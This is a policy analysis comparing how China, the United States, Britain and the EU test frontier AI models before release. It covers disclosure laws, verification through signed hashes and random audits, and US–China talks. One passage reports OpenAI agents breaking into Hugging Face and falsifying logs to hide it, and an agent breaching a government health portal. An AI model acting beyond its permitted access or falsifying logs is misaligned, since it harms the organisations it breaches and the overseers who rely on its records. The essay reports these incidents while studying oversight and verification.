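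American developers usually publish a system card with a major model. It can run to more than a hundred pages and typically covers tests of the model's ability to hack, help with biological weapons and act without supervision. But the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to publish. Developers have also sometimes skipped the card or published it late. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying the model was not at the frontier. Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later.

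California has since made part of this practice mandatory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the time a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of material removed and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require an independent audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

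Two government institutes also test some models before release, but both depend on the developers' cooperation. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute, now called CAISI, early access to major models. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together. Their joint reports describe tasks and scores in biology, hacking and software development. The Sonnet report came out about four weeks after the model, and the o1 report about two weeks after, so customers could not have used them to decide whether to start using the models right away.

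In 2026, after official alarm about Anthropic's Mythos, President Trump signed an executive order that provides for 30 days of government oversight before a model is deployed. The process is voluntary, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), a discussion among China specialists. If a company announces that it took part, outsiders will know that officials had a chance to look at the model, but not what they tested.

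Private testers often work on terms that the developer sets. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and stated in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. This disclosure lets readers take the approval requirement into account, which they can't do when a tester doesn't mention similar terms.

Some outsiders get no access. ChinaFile reports that Chinese officials asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model and did not get it. Even the EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait until some weeks after Anthropic announced the model in April.

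Serious failures have become public in other ways. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The Australian government later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not have to be reported.

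### What the EU can demand

The EU has the strongest legal powers over dangerous-capability tests. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models (those that people can adapt to many tasks) on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The EU phased in the Act's duties, and those for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

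Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models that present "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, document attempts to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents. Articles 91 to 93 let the European Commission demand documents, test a model directly or through independent experts, and restrict or recall it. Developers that break the rules can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

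The EU's powers over AI developers mainly help the regulator. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice promise to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report by about the time they launch a model covered by its safety commitments. They have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and officials must protect trade secrets in the material they receive. A European reader may therefore know much less about a test than the AI Office does, just as a Chinese reader knows less than the Cyberspace Administration of China.

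The AI Act could also apply to Chinese developers. As adopted, it presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that at least one Chinese model used about twice that amount. If its developer offered it in Europe, the Article 55 duties would apply even if the weights were free to download. The Commission could then ask a Chinese company for test results on dangers that China's launch rules do not cover. Enforcement would be harder against a company with no offices or revenue in Europe, and the company could choose not to offer the model there.

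### The four questions in four jurisdictions

Each cell in the table names the source or law behind it.

| | China | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a test take place? | Bit Wise: officials list accepted services, which implies some testing | California's 2025 Act: large developers must publish a summary of their assessments | The 2024 joint reports: UK AISI names two models it tested | AI Act, Article 55: developers must evaluate systemic-risk models and document their adversarial tests |
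| What did it measure? | GB/T 45654-2025: 31 content risks, with pass marks | CAISI on GLM-5.2: named cyber benchmarks, plus private questions on biology | UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3: steps completed in a simulated attack | Code of Practice: the AI Office gets a full report, the public at most a summary |
| Which version? | GB/T 45654-2025: the model's direct answers, before output filters | CAISI on GLM-5.2: American models with filters off for ability tests and on for safeguard tests | UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3: published before the weights, so presumably the served version | AI Act, Article 92: the Commission can demand access to the model |
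| Did the result change the release? | Financial Times: one company failed, tried again and passed | ChinaFile: Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability | Prabhakar and colleagues: Britain relies on existing sector regulators, so a bad result has no set consequence | AI Act, Article 93: the Commission can restrict or recall a model |

The European column consists almost entirely of powers and duties, because by late November 2026 the Commission had been able to enforce the rules for less than four months. The British and American columns are based on a few models whose developers cooperated or whose weights anyone could download. None of the columns describes a typical model release.

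### Counting reports as if they were tests

SemiAnalysis found that 3.6% of Chinese releases had a published safety result. That figure depends on both how much companies test and how much they publish, so comparing it with the long system cards of American companies does not show whether Chinese companies test less.

A researcher cannot tell from published results how many models were tested without also knowing what share of results developers publish. Suppose the researcher finds results for 30% of American releases and 3% of Chinese ones. If American developers publish results for 60% of the models they test, they tested 50% of their releases. Chinese developers tested 60% of theirs if they publish results for 5% of the models they test, but only 10% if they publish results for 30%.

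Differences in disclosure law also distort counts of public documents. California requires large developers to publish a summary, while European and Chinese regulators receive reports that mostly stay unpublished. Europe could therefore appear to disclose almost as little as China, even if every developer in Europe obeyed the law.

A fairer comparison would take each developer's most capable model from the same few months and check whether the company can show a test result, with a date, for a particular risk such as hacking. The Future of Life Institute's survey comes closest, but only one of the three Chinese companies answered it.

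### Setting a law against a voluntary practice

China requires tests before a public chatbot launches, while the American government only invites developers to take part in a review. American companies test whether their models can help with biological weapons, while China's launch rules include no such test. Both comparisons set Chinese legal requirements against voluntary American practice, but they give opposite impressions of which country is more careful.

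Prabhakar and colleagues examined official documents from seven countries and the EU as of 15 August 2026. They scored what the documents provide on paper and didn't treat a commitment as proof that anyone kept it. They recorded legal force separately from content, and point out that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a statute does and still carry no penalty.

A comparison of laws should cover China's launch rules, the EU's AI Act and California's statute. All three impose duties around the time of release, but the Chinese rules mainly concern content, while the European rules focus on systemic risk and the Californian rules on publication. A comparison of practices should instead pair Tencent's statement about Hy4 and biological experiments with a similar statement in an American system card.

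The labels "binding" and "voluntary" can be misleading. GB/T 45654-2025 is only a recommended standard, but the filing gives Chinese developers strong reason to meet it. In the United States, a company that sells to the government might find it awkward to refuse a voluntary review.

Legal duties can also end abruptly. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of tests in which specialists tried to misuse those models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A comparison of laws would then have shown the United States falling behind, even if companies had kept testing exactly as before.

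### Treating a content pass as a dangerous-capability test

Public chatbots in China must generally pass a safety assessment before launch, but American officials can learn almost nothing from this requirement about whether the models can hack.

A 10% failure rate is acceptable in the Chinese content test, but a 10% success rate at hacking would be dangerous because an attacker can keep trying. Kimi K3, for example, completed the simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, but if the rate is 10%, an attacker has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts (1 − 0.9⁷) and about a 90% chance in 22.

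Readers could also mistake American safety results for evidence that a model meets Chinese content rules. A system card that reports hacking scores would not help the CAC judge whether a model spreads false rumours or insults a national hero. An American model judged safe in dangerous-capability tests could fail a Chinese content test because of its answers about Taiwan.

There is some overlap, since terrorism is on the Chinese list of risks and a tester might well ask a model about bombs. But because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", Chinese and American officials could agree to compare methods of "safety testing" while having quite different tests in mind.

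### Checking a test without exposing secrets

Verification is also weak in other countries. In a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Most had set up institutions but were weaker on evaluation and verification, and fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. They call for test results that others can compare, interpret and review, and for checks on whether companies keep their commitments. Both are possible without requiring a company to publish its weights or explain how to carry out an attack.

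An evaluator inside the company could answer more of the four questions than anyone outside. With a staff account and access to release meetings, the evaluator could watch a test, confirm which version of the model was tested and see whether managers acted on a bad result. The public would need only a short statement of the findings. But an evaluator who depends on the company for access may hesitate to criticise it, so the company would have to guarantee access for a fixed period and the right to publish without its approval.

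Letting outside experts work inside AI laboratories could be easier within one country than between rivals. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's experts work inside its leading laboratories. In China, the confidentiality rule in the Interim Measures would also restrict what domestic evaluators could say about an official assessment.

Shared testing protocols would avoid that problem, because each country would test its own models. The two sides would agree on the tasks, time limits, number of attempts and scoring, then exchange results. They could start with an open-weight model to check that both were running the test in the same way. The closely matching ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 suggest that this is possible for a hacking benchmark. This trial would not show whether either side honestly reported the results for its closed models.

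The tasks would also need to be kept confidential, because a developer that saw them early could train on them, and detailed questions about pathogens might themselves be dangerous. For biology, the two sides might have to compare only which abilities they test for and what result would stop a release.

Signed records would help establish which version a developer tested, and when. A computer can reduce a file of weights to a short string called a hash, which changes if even one parameter changes. The developer would record this hash with the test's name, date and result, sign the record with a private digital key, and give a copy to an outside body. Anyone who later downloaded the weights could compute their hash and compare it with the record to see whether the developer had tested that exact file. For a model offered as an online service, the record would also need hashes of the filters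 and any hidden instructions.

A company that wanted to keep a score private could file only a hash of the record and reveal the contents later. It would need to add a long random number to the record before hashing it. Otherwise, if the score were a whole number from 0 to 100 and the other details were known, someone could hash all 101 possible records and find the one that matched.

A signature proves who made a record and that nobody has altered it since, but the score in it may still be false. A developer could also run a test ten times and sign only the best result. To prevent this, the developer would have to register and number each test before running it, so that a missing result left a visible gap. The falsified logs in the Hugging Face case are a reason to also keep the signing key and the original records where the model under test cannot reach them.

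Independent auditors could then check whether the records were true without repeating every test. Suppose a developer has signed 200 results and falsified 20 of them. An auditor who repeats 10 tests at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one false result, and with 30 the chance is about 97%. If only one of the 200 is false, repeating 10 gives a 5% chance of finding it. Random checks are therefore good at exposing widespread cheating, but auditors should always repeat the few tests that decide a release.

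Audits would work better if companies had their own reasons to keep good records. A Model Artificial Intelligence Law drafted by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences might give them a reason. According to ChinaFile, it would hold developers liable for inadequate safety testing and put the burden of proof on providers. It would also impose a penalty of at least a year's wages on companies that retaliate against employees who report safety concerns. The draft is an academic proposal and may never become law, though earlier scholarly drafts have influenced Chinese legislation.

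The most workable arrangement between the United States and China is probably an agreed testing protocol that each country runs at home, with a domestic auditor checking signed records of the tests. Each government would still have to trust the other's auditor to some extent. But an auditor who certified false results for an open-weight model would risk exposure, because anyone could download the model and repeat the test.

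### Why Beijing and Washington object

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged American laboratories to slow down so that safeguards could catch up. The Trump administration refused, arguing that the United States could not slow down unless China did. Beijing also rejected a coordinated slowdown, and China Daily published an opinion article calling the idea a "self-serving bid for profit". Responding to this reaction on the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, argued that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

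Schaefer thinks this response looked more dismissive than it was, given how much AI regulation Beijing is already planning. She links Beijing's suspicion to two other disputes. Open-weight models have become a geopolitical position for China, and roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones. China and the United States also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Beijing argues that a ban would be an unfair trade practice and a sign that the United States wants technological hegemony.

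Given those disputes, an American proposal to require tests before developers publish model weights could easily look like a restraint on Chinese companies. That objection would have some force, since the best American models are closed and the rule would not apply to them. It would be much weaker against a protocol that covered each country's most capable models, however they were released. The objection also does not explain why Chinese developers publish so little about tests they have already run.

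American critics doubt that Beijing would deal honestly in talks on AI, ChinaFile reports. They say China has a record of deception in arms control and military communication, and would use the talks to complain about export controls. Others worry about giving away an advantage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

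Distrust is a reason to want signed records and repeatable tests, which require less trust. The worry about helping a competitor is harder to answer, because a good hacking test also gives developers a target for training their models. The two governments could limit that risk by starting with old software flaws that vendors have already patched.

### Has the US–China dialogue covered testing?

American and Chinese officials held a single round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024. ChinaFile says the talks made no meaningful progress and that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation.

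Chinese and US officials met again in the United States in September 2026. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the talks, which covered AI's risks and public benefits, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as part of wider consultations on economic and trade issues. Neither account mentions testing models before release.

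Trump and Xi endorsed further talks at their Washington summit later that month. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry described a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a channel for reporting incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

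The clearest sign that the United States and China might discuss testing came on 10 November, when Bessent said in prepared remarks that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He didn't say whether this would include results or only general advice. On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been technical-level conversations but there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

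Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Xinhua report in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Military use is also separate from how a company tests a chatbot or a coding model.

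United Daily News reported that the two governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. It is unconfirmed whether that meeting took place or whether testing was on the agenda.

The channel for reporting AI incidents between the United States and China may produce results sooner. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital as an example. China introduced reporting measures in 2025, although they concern cybersecurity in general, so the United States may have more rules to write.
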